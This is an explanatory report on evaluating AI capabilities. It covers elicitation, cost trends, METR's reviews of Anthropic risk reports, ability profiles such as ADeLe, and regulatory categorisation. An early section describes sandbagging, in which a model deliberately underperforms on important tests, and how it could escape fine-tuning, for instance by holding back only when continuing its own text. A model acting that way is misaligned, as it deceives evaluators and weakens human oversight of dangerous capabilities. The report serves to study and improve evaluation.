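Evaluators' skill in the relevant subject matters as well as their number, since a hundred good programmers are a poor substitute for one experienced virologist. METR's protocol also mentions legal and ethical limits, which attackers would ignore, on how realistic a test can be.

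Evaluators need a different argument when the model may perform below its ability because it is averse to harmful tasks, imitates a mediocre human, or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They can't directly check for an ability that the model never shows, so they have to train it on tasks where they can recognise good work and hope that the effect carries over to other tasks.

The simplest method is to prompt a version of the model that the developer has trained to help with everything. If the model is generally reluctant to do harmful tasks, it will also show that reluctance during training, which will probably remove it. But a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on only the few most important tests. It may never do so during training, so training would not correct it.

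Evaluators can fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself. For this to work on a model that is holding back on the test, the model must also hold back on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must change its behaviour on the test. Redwood describes how each condition can fail.

Dangerous tasks are scarce, so the training set may not include those on which the model holds back. If the model holds back on one of ten tasks, and evaluators split the tasks randomly and evenly between training and testing, that task has a 50% chance of being left out of training. Evaluators may also deliberately keep the two sets different, because a model trained on the test task might learn the skill rather than reveal that it already had it.

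Supervised fine-tuning has a further weakness if the model can recognise its own writing. The model is trained on solutions that people wrote, but in the test it continues its own text. It could imitate the human solutions well in training and still hold back whenever the preceding text is its own. Redwood suggests inserting human-written passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who will write the next passage.

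The penalty also depends on whether someone can tell good work from bad. Human graders can't reward a strategy if they don't see its merit, and a model can't learn a strategy from human demonstrations if no person would use it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like people might lower their scores. Redwood expects graders to keep up for some time, because a person can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes. A model trained with reinforcement learning can discover its own strategies, but only those it happens to try.

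If the conditions don't hold, a developer can still argue that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood considers three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. When Redwood wrote, models were barely able to reason about such deception. The sandbagging experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe have since made it harder to claim that a model can't sandbag. The other two kinds of evidence work only where evaluators know what score to expect. For example, nobody has a good idea of how well a model should be able to disguise its internal activity from a monitoring tool, so a low score would look normal.

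The password experiments offer only limited support for generalisation, because those models did not adapt to the test. Human-bounding elicitation therefore seems the stronger of the two arguments, at least for a closed model and a well-defined group of attackers, but it provides very little evidence about what a model might do on its own initiative.

### What official texts require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation and reducing the risk of sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant malicious users, and give the model the tools and scaffolds it is expected to have in use. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for insufficient elicitation and later improvements,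 but lets the developer decide its size.

The leading developers' 2025 policies set similar aims in different ways. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to testing models that rarely refuse, at their highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, and to adding fine-tuning if it planned to release the weights. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic told testers to assume that attackers might bypass safeguards or steal the model, and to forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind included a safety margin in its thresholds by setting alert levels meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability.

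These thresholds can change, and a margin calculated for an old threshold may be too small for the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

In September 2024, METR asked the US AI Safety Institute to say more about elicitation in its draft guidance on managing misuse risk. Britain's AISI set a demanding example for computing budgets by experimenting with very long runs. METR's old protocol is still unusual in stating a minimum budget per task. Two developers could both claim "state-of-the-art" elicitation after spending very different amounts, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had done too little.

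### How long a bound lasts

An upper bound usually assumes that an attacker has a limited budget, but the same budget buys more each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

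Suppose evaluators find that a dangerous task costs $1 million in computing, 100 times more than the $10,000 available to the attackers they are concerned about. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the task will come within reach after about 21 months. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The task would stay out of reach for about 13 months at a constant 75-fold rate, and for about three years at 4.7-fold.

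These rates come from benchmark questions, and a cyberattack or a laboratory project may involve costs that don't fall as quickly. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact. The estimate also tracks the cheapest model available at each date, so most of the decline may come from newer models. It is a reasonable guide to when attackers will be able to afford a given level of performance from any model, but it probably overstates how fast one old model becomes cheaper to run.

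Better methods can also use up a margin without any change in price. The invented model with an L of 2.5 was about 0.45 below the one-hour threshold, so if new scaffolds and training methods added 0.1 a month, it would reach the threshold in about four and a half months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over months.

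Redwood proposes treating each evaluation as valid for a short period and repeating it as conditions change. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly called for new tests once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Repeated testing works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a worse result.

### A safety argument that depends on limited capability

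Bounding a model's capabilities also requires tests that the model can fail. When Anthropic prepared its February 2026 risk report, most of its autonomy tests were no longer very informative because its models had reached the top of the scale. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its finding about capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Such a survey can draw on months of practical experience, but it has no held-out test set, and the respondents work for the developer.

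METR soon had the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Drawing also on general trends and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

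By September, METR was relying mainly on evidence from the developer. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, and background trends. It supplemented this evidence with its own tests during ten business days of access. An outsider with so little time could hardly carry out the full procedure in METR's guidelines, let alone match a determined attacker.

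The difficulty of bounding capability matters because developers' safety arguments depend on such bounds. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Further claims concern how likely misalignment is and how well monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm.

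In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

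The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Even so, their reasoning makes the safety case depend on the claim that evaluators find hardest to establish. In June, METR could not bound the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, using its own tasks. Those tasks mostly tested software and research skills, so they do not show that the model can act covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

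## Describing a system by a fixed list of characteristics

Evaluators who test for one dangerous ability at a time have to start again for each new danger. Some researchers and public bodies instead describe every system with the same list of characteristics. If each entry is a score for an ability, the list is an ability profile.

Scoring systems on the same scales makes them easy to compare. If the scales also apply to tasks, a user can check a system's profile against a task that nobody has tried it on. Legislators also need stable features to define categories such as the EU's "general-purpose AI models", whose providers have had special legal duties since August 2025.

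An ordinary benchmark score is less useful for these purposes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because this score is an average, it predicts the same chance of success on an easy AIME problem as on a very hard one. It is also a poor guide to the model's results on other mathematics tests.

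### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven cover broad abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. Another rates how unusual a task is, because a model may have memorised a familiar question. The last rates how long a competent person would need for the task, because ten easy sums offer more chances for a slip than one. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

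Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to "5+". A written guide describes every level and gives three example questions for each. To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues tied them to how rare the ability is among people. A random group of 10ˡ people should almost always include at least one who can answer a question at level l, so for a level-3 question the group is 1,000 people.

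This was only a rule of thumb for writing the guides, since the researchers did not test groups of people, and one of their examples fits it badly. In the Sally-Anne test, someone moves a girl's marble while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for modelling minds, yet most children can answer it by about the age of five. Reaching level 4 may therefore be much rarer on one scale than on another.

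The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating them all on 18 scales would have taken about 2,900 to 5,800 hours. The researchers used GPT-4o instead. To check its ratings, five of them rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. Raters who had not helped to develop the method might have agreed less with GPT-4o.

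The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also requires most of the other abilities. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published research, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run it on all the questions and then, at each level, keep only those that make no higher demand on any other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level and take the model's ability to be the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions remained and the ability was 4.3. The model should therefore get about half of the questions right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer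 at level 5.

Unlike an average score, this ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If the testers had included each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3.

Across 15 models, the largest differences in knowledge came from model size. Models trained to reason were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling minds, although the result for modelling minds rests on only about 300 questions. OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 was the most accurate model, answering 84% of all the questions correctly. Some ability scores were above 5, where the set has few questions, so those scores depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Today's stronger models need a harder set. Zhou and colleagues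 propose rating the "5+" questions again on a second scale, from 5 to 10+.

### One prediction worked through

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities and a task that makes a demand on two of them:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail, and the reason is its second ability. To put a number on this, suppose that the chance of meeting each demand is

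P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (ability − demand))),

where 1.5 is an invented value for the steepness of the curve. The chance of meeting the second demand is then 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, and the chance of meeting the third is 98.9%. The first and fourth abilities don't matter here because the task doesn't need them. If the system has to meet both demands and a strength can't make up for a weakness, it succeeds 0.047 × 0.989, or about 4.7%, of the time.

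By the same calculation, simplifying the task so that the second demand fell from 4 to 2 would raise the chance of success to 49%. Improving the system's second ability from 2 to 3 would raise it only to 18%, and improving the third would make almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues make their predictions with a random forest, a statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They train a separate forest for each model on the questions' demand ratings and the model's right and wrong answers, which lets it learn how the demands combine. The forest doesn't use the 18 ability scores, so its accuracy is evidence that the demand ratings are useful, but not direct evidence that the profile alone predicts equally well.

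### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues measure the predictor's accuracy mainly with AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

They compared the demand ratings with two other predictors. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The other used an average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

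| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand ratings grows as the questions become less familiar. Predictions based on them are also more accurate about the probability of success. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Training on the demand ratings took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

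Microsoft's summary gives a higher figure, "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. On new tasks it was 0.85, and an AUROC is in any case not the share of predictions that come true. (Zhou and colleagues' work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, and the published figures may differ from those in the 2025 version.)

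The reasoning models were the hardest to predict on new benchmarks. GPT-4o's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If they are right, adding harder questions would fix the problem, but for now the method works least well for the kind of model that leads the field.

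The "new tasks" were also all text questions with a definite answer, and none required an agent to work through many steps with tools. The researchers had removed more than a quarter of their original 21,996 questions, mostly because the question was ambiguous or subjective, the answer key looked wrong, or the two AI graders disagreed. Real users' requests aren't filtered this way, so success on them is probably harder to predict.

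*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also uses the ratings to estimate, before a model answers, the risk that it will fail, and to examine when and why other signs of reliability are wrong.

### Whether a few factors would do

Prediction may not require all eighteen scales, since Zhou and colleagues reached similar accuracy with only six. The remaining scales help explain failures but add little to the predictions.

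Factor analysis, a method that psychologists use on human test scores, takes this idea further. Instead of choosing the scales in advance, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that explain why some scores rise together. With two factors, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = benchmark average + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + error,

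where f₁ and f₂ describe the model, and the weights w₁ and w₂ show how much the benchmark depends on each factor.

Such analyses do find a few common factors behind many benchmarks, but the factors change with the models in the sample. Zhou and colleagues compare two studies, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023 and by Ilić and Gignac in 2024. The studies reached different conclusions only a few months apart, most likely because they covered different models. Some invented scores show how this can happen:

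| Model | Knowledge test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 80 |
| D | 35 | 85 |

For models A, B and C, a single factor, which a researcher might call general ability, accounts for both scores. Adding D, a small model with a lot of reasoning training, makes a second factor necessary, which changes the description of A, B and C even though the models themselves are the same. This is less of a problem with people, because the human population changes slowly, whereas new kinds of model appear every year.

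ADeLe avoids it by fixing the scales first and calculating each model's abilities from that model's results alone. But the results depend partly on the questions. For example, if most questions that need a lot of logic also need a lot of abstraction, the method can't separate the two abilities well.

### Levels described in words

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a list for policymakers that relies more on expert judgement. Its AI Capability Indicators, still in beta, cover nine domains: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and learning, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels, which experts describe in a paragraph or so. The experts place current systems on the scale using benchmarks where good ones exist and well-known examples otherwise.

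On the language scale, level 1 is keyword matching, such as a simple web search, and level 5 includes learning any language from a small amount of text. The OECD put the most advanced language models at about level 3 and Apple's assistant Siri at the low end of level 2.

Systems at the same level can differ greatly. On the social interaction scale, ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2. ChatGPT has a strong memory for past interactions but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Someone choosing a companion for a care home would learn more from these differences than from the shared level.

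The ratings also go out of date quickly. For problem solving, the OECD judged that language models could cope with everyday wording, a level-3 skill, but that the kinds of problem they could solve were closer to level 1, which covers structured problems like those in standardised school and professional tests. By 2026, the models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments were solving more than half of a small set of advanced mathematics problems, so that rating no longer fits the strongest models.

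The indicators are easier to read than an ADeLe profile, and they include vision and robotics, which ADeLe leaves out. But they are too coarse to predict whether a system will succeed at a particular task.

### From a profile to a legal category

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Under a simpler test in the Act's introductory text, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Parameters are easy to count but only an indirect sign of what a model can do.

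Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring generality from abilities instead. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, although it does not represent the Commission's position. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and, to limit the burden on developers, reduce them to four domains:

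- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

An evaluator would measure each domain with ADeLe, compare the results with human performance, and combine the four scores into one measure of generality. A model above some threshold would count as general-purpose. Burden and colleagues do not set the threshold or choose a formula, but they compare several kinds of average. The choice can decide the outcome, as two invented models show:

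| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 2.29 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the uneven model higher, while the other two formulas penalise its weak domain and rank it lower. With a threshold of 2.5, the uneven model would count as general-purpose under the first two formulas but not under the third. "Significant generality" suggests breadth, which is a reason to use a formula that penalises gaps. However, a developer might then escape the category by leaving one domain weak, and Burden and colleagues want a test that is hard to manipulate.

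The study's four authors designed their approach to stay relevant for about two years and expect regulators to keep revising the thresholds. All four also worked on ADeLe, so the study isn't an independent endorsement of it.

### Profiles of AI agents

A list of cognitive abilities leaves out much of what matters about an agent, such as how far it acts without asking anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents on four graded dimensions:

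- autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction or control
- efficacy, the capacity to affect the surroundings
- goal complexity, how complicated the goals are that the agent can pursue
- generality, the range of tasks and domains in which it can work

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel arrived at the dimensions by comparing seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The autonomy scale adapts the six levels engineers use for self-driving vehicles. A system at the lowest level can act only as its user dictates. The grades are categories with written descriptions, so placing a system in one takes judgement, as it does with the OECD's levels.

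They drew up profiles for four systems: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. A single scale from "simple" to "advanced" would fit these systems badly. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but only produced text.

The profiles are meant to match oversight to the system. An agent that follows a fixed workflow may need little supervision, while one that chooses its own steps may need stricter testing and monitoring. Applying the same rules to both would either burden the first or leave gaps in the oversight of the second. However, the four dimensions don't include particular skills, so two agents with identical profiles could differ greatly in what they know about, say, making pathogens.

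### Lists of dangerous capabilities

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to search for the models' best performance, and it also lists what to look for. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the list. Some of the capabilities are dangerous in themselves, such as attacking computer systems, helping with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Others, such as long-term planning and using tools, are mostly useful but could make a harmful system more effective. The propensities include hallucination (presenting false information as fact), discrimination and collusion with other AI systems. The list doesn't include a scale like ADeLe's.

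Prandi and colleagues asked how much of this list common benchmarks cover. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, had a language model assign them to the Code's categories, and checked its judgments against 597 questions that human experts had labelled. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for the other 20 categories. No question tested evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

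The gap is real, but the study's design makes it look wider than it is. Prandi and colleagues left out programming and mathematics benchmarks, which are relevant to some of the Code's capabilities, and the agent tests that METR and AISI run. Quiz questions could hardly test self-replication. The hallucination figure may also partly reflect how the questions were labelled, because a wrong answer to almost any factual question is false information presented as fact. The result is a good reason not to accept ordinary benchmark scores as proof of compliance, but it isn't evidence that nobody tests for the missing capabilities.

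In September 2026, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, published a much shorter list, intended to let regulators compare how dangerous different models are. It has three parts:

- how much hazardous knowledge a model reveals in multiple-choice questions
- how well it resists repeated attempts to get harmful help
- how usable its harmful answers are when it does comply, reported together with how often it withholds such answers

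Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and when resistance failed, the answers from more resistant models were no less usable. Correlations between knowledge, resistance and usability ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so none can substitute for the others. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but resistance improved in only some.

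Unlike Burden and colleagues, Jin and colleagues do not combine the parts into one number, because the parts have different units and an average would be meaningless. They also use the profile only to rank models. The AI judge ranked the models in much the same order as three human experts, but its scores were around 20 points higher on a 100-point scale.

### Whether the values describe a model or a system

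The lists differ in what their values describe, which affects whether a buyer or regulator can apply those values to another product built on the same model.

| List | How values are assigned | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | Curves fitted to test results | A model in one text-only configuration |
| OECD indicators | Expert judgement | Mostly named systems, sometimes a whole class of models |
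| Burden and colleagues | ADeLe scores combined into one | A model, with the role of other components left open |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Written categories | A configured system |
| Code of Practice | Developers' own evaluations | A model, with its context of use considered separately |
| Jin and colleagues | Questions, adversarial conversations and an AI judge | A commercial service, including its filters |

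ADeLe's scores describe how models perform under particular settings. Zhou and colleagues gave the models no tools. They asked the ordinary models to reason step by step and limited their answers to 2,000 tokens, while the reasoning models could use 16,384. They ran o1 at its "low" reasoning setting, so its profile may understate what it could do with more effort. A profile that predicts performance well in this configuration may not hold in another.

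Burden and colleagues recognise that the AI Act classifies models but defines a general-purpose model partly by developers' ability to build it into many different systems. They therefore argue that an evaluator should consider how interfaces and other components affect performance, but they don't settle how many to include. The Code's list raises the same difficulty, because an evaluator must connect a model to tools or a robot before observing how it uses them.

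Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the ambiguity by naming the configuration they profile, "Claude 3.5 with tool use", rather than only the model. An operator could lower the same agent's autonomy without changing the model by requiring it to ask for approval before every step.

The resistance score in Jin and colleagues' profile depends partly on the company that runs the service. Some services filtered out up to 78.6% of harmful exchanges before the user saw a reply, and separating these cases from the models' own refusals changed the expected-harm ranking. A customer who uses the same model through a service without such a filter can't rely on the published score.

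## Whether a fixed list is enough when the configuration changes

A fixed list could mean that the dimensions stay the same or that a system's values on those dimensions stay the same. A hospital chart has the same headings every day, such as temperature and blood pressure, but the readings change. Fixed values are much harder to defend than fixed dimensions, because almost any change in configuration can alter them.

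### How the values move

*Your Prompt is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show how a tool changes a task. Alice wants to know how many pieces of fruit she has. With a notebook, she has to count the fruit and add up the numbers herself. A calculator does the addition for her, and with a model that accepts images, she only has to provide a photograph and ask a question. These tools reduce what the task demands of Alice without improving her arithmetic.

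An evaluator who gives a model a calculator can record the change as either a higher ability or a lower demand. Suppose the model has a quantitative ability of 2 and a long multiplication has a demand of 4. By the formula in the previous section, the model succeeds 4.7% of the time. Raising the ability to 5 or lowering the demand to 1 gives the same predicted success rate, 82%. The two records lead to different predictions for a word problem that also has a demand of 4, but is hard because the model must work out what to calculate. With an ability of 5, the predicted rate is again 82%, although the calculator probably leaves the actual rate near 5%. Lowering the multiplication's demand therefore describes the change better, but ADeLe rates each question once, from its text, for all systems.

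An agent with a tool also needs skills that the tool doesn't provide. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent with a search engine still has to judge when searching is better than relying on memory, and one with a code interpreter still has to know how to check the output.

Fine-tuning can raise one ability and leave another low. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, did well at logic but had low knowledge scores. This is only indirect evidence, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the same models before fine-tuning. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluators must treat a fine-tuned model as a new black box, since they can't predict which of its other abilities the training has changed.

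Extra reasoning has uneven effects too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models with and without thinking mode on tasks that involve individual characters in a text. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four easy tasks, while Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one worked example. To measure such effects, evaluators need to compare the same model with reasoning on and off. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) did this for 11 models and found no significant loss of a conversational quality it calls "warm restraint". The large losses appeared only in comparisons between reasoning models and separately trained chat models.

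Measuring every configuration quickly becomes impractical. Ten prompts, five tools that can each be on or off, four token budgets and three fine-tuned versions give 10 × 2⁵ × 4 × 3 = 3,840 configurations. Running ADeLe's 16,108 questions once in each would take about 62 million replies, and each additional tool would double that number. However, many of these configurations would behave alike. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that coding agents have anywhere from no tools to 37 kinds of action, but nearly all of them can read, search, edit and execute code, including one that does all four through a single command line.

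Some agents also change their own configuration during a run. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), an agent that lacks a suitable tool can request up to five more. In *Emergence World* (2026), agents in a simulated society can write new tools and propose them for approval. Once a tool is approved, every agent can use it. An evaluator can't list such a system's tools before the run starts.

### Dimensions that nobody listed

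A new use may depend on something that no dimension covers. ADeLe's 18 scales leave out navigation, images and robotics, and Zhou and colleagues invite other researchers to add scales for these and for propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* has since measured propensities alongside ADeLe's abilities.

Burden's critique explains why evaluators want general dimensions. A general-purpose model can receive tasks in any combination, such as solving an equation in the form of a Latin poem. The number of tests needed to cover these tasks evenly grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. With 18 scales of six levels each, there are about 100 trillion combinations of demands. Burden therefore wants evaluators to measure the abilities that explain success and use them to predict results on untested combinations, which is the aim of ADeLe.

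His other main complaint is that many tests don't measure the ability they are named after. He imagines a system that can't recognise the tone of a text but does well on a test of film reviews by identifying the film and looking up its average rating. He admits that this might seem contrived, but an agent with web access could now do it, much as Kapoor and colleagues' agents looked up benchmark answers.

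Burden also objects to lists of "dangerous capabilities". He argues that writing malware is a dangerous use of programming ability, which people also use to defend computers. In his view, evaluators should measure the general ability and find out when a system would use it harmfully. This would keep the list short, but it relies heavily on prediction from general abilities. Such prediction worked least well for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks, so direct tests of dangerous tasks still seem necessary.

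Adding a dimension whenever a gap appears also has drawbacks. Evaluators need new questions and have to retest old systems, or those systems' profiles will be incomplete. They also need evidence that the new dimension is separate from the others. One test, given in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is whether scores on two mathematics benchmarks are more closely related to each other than to scores on a geography quiz. If they aren't, the benchmarks give no reason to treat mathematical reasoning as a separate ability.

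### Keeping the dimensions and updating the values

Defenders of a fixed list can accept that the values change with the configuration. They can keep the same dimensions and measure each configuration separately, so that a model gets one profile with a calculator and another without it. ADeLe suits this approach because adding a profile doesn't alter the existing ones.

The approach would be much cheaper if evaluators could predict some of the values. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested a way to do this with 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. He treated an agent's ability as a sum:

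ability = model's contribution + scaffold's contribution + adjustment for the particular pair.

The adjustment covers anything the other two terms don't explain, including luck and differences between versions of a scaffold. Most models had run in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the contributions. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair adjustment for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many more models had run in several scaffolds, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

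Bulut then predicted the scores of runs he had left out of the calculation. When the data included other runs with the same model and others with the same scaffold, his average error was 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. This is accurate enough to be useful, but averaging the scores of the model's other runs did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. When the data included other runs with only the model or only the scaffold, his error rose to about 11 points.

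These results support the defenders as long as the configurations are fairly similar. The scaffolds mostly let models do the same basic things with code, so the study doesn't show what happens when a tool takes over an ability. It also estimates a single ability for each agent, so the same sum may not work for each of ADeLe's 18 scales.

### Whether a score keeps its meaning

Comparing values across configurations also requires measurement invariance, which means that a scale has the same meaning under every condition. If two test-takers have the same ability, they should have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

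P(correct | ability, question, condition) = P(correct | ability, question).

Psychologists check, for example, whether a question is harder for non-native speakers than for native speakers of equal ability. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers need evidence of invariance to interpret a difference in scores as a difference in underlying ability.

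The calculator example violates this condition. The multiplication and the word problem are rated equally demanding on the quantitative scale, but with the calculator the model solves 82% of one kind and about 5% of the other. No single quantitative ability predicts both results. If the test contained equal numbers of each, the evaluator would see a success rate of about 43% and assign an ability that was wrong for both.

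Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that evaluators can't claim invariance for MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, when developers have fine-tuned the models to different degrees on different data. A model trained heavily on law may get a higher average score than one that is much better at chemistry.

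In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a scale kept its meaning when reasoning models arrived. They used 66 models' results on 1,055 competitive programming problems, which human organisers had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether models released after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview, did better on the hard problems than that estimate predicted.

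The later models' odds of solving a hard problem were about 1.5 times what the scale predicted, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. So the same ability score implied somewhat different results before and after the change. The size of the effect is uncertain. Leaving out OpenAI's models cut it by about two-thirds, and the data are not enough to show that it would hold for a new family of models. Several things changed in the same period, so reasoning training may not be the only cause.

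Most of the apparent change in METR's data on longer tasks was consistent with a single rising ability. Meng and colleagues found that later models gained fastest on harder tasks largely because they were already close to the maximum on easy ones. A fixed scale can therefore describe a lot of progress reasonably well.

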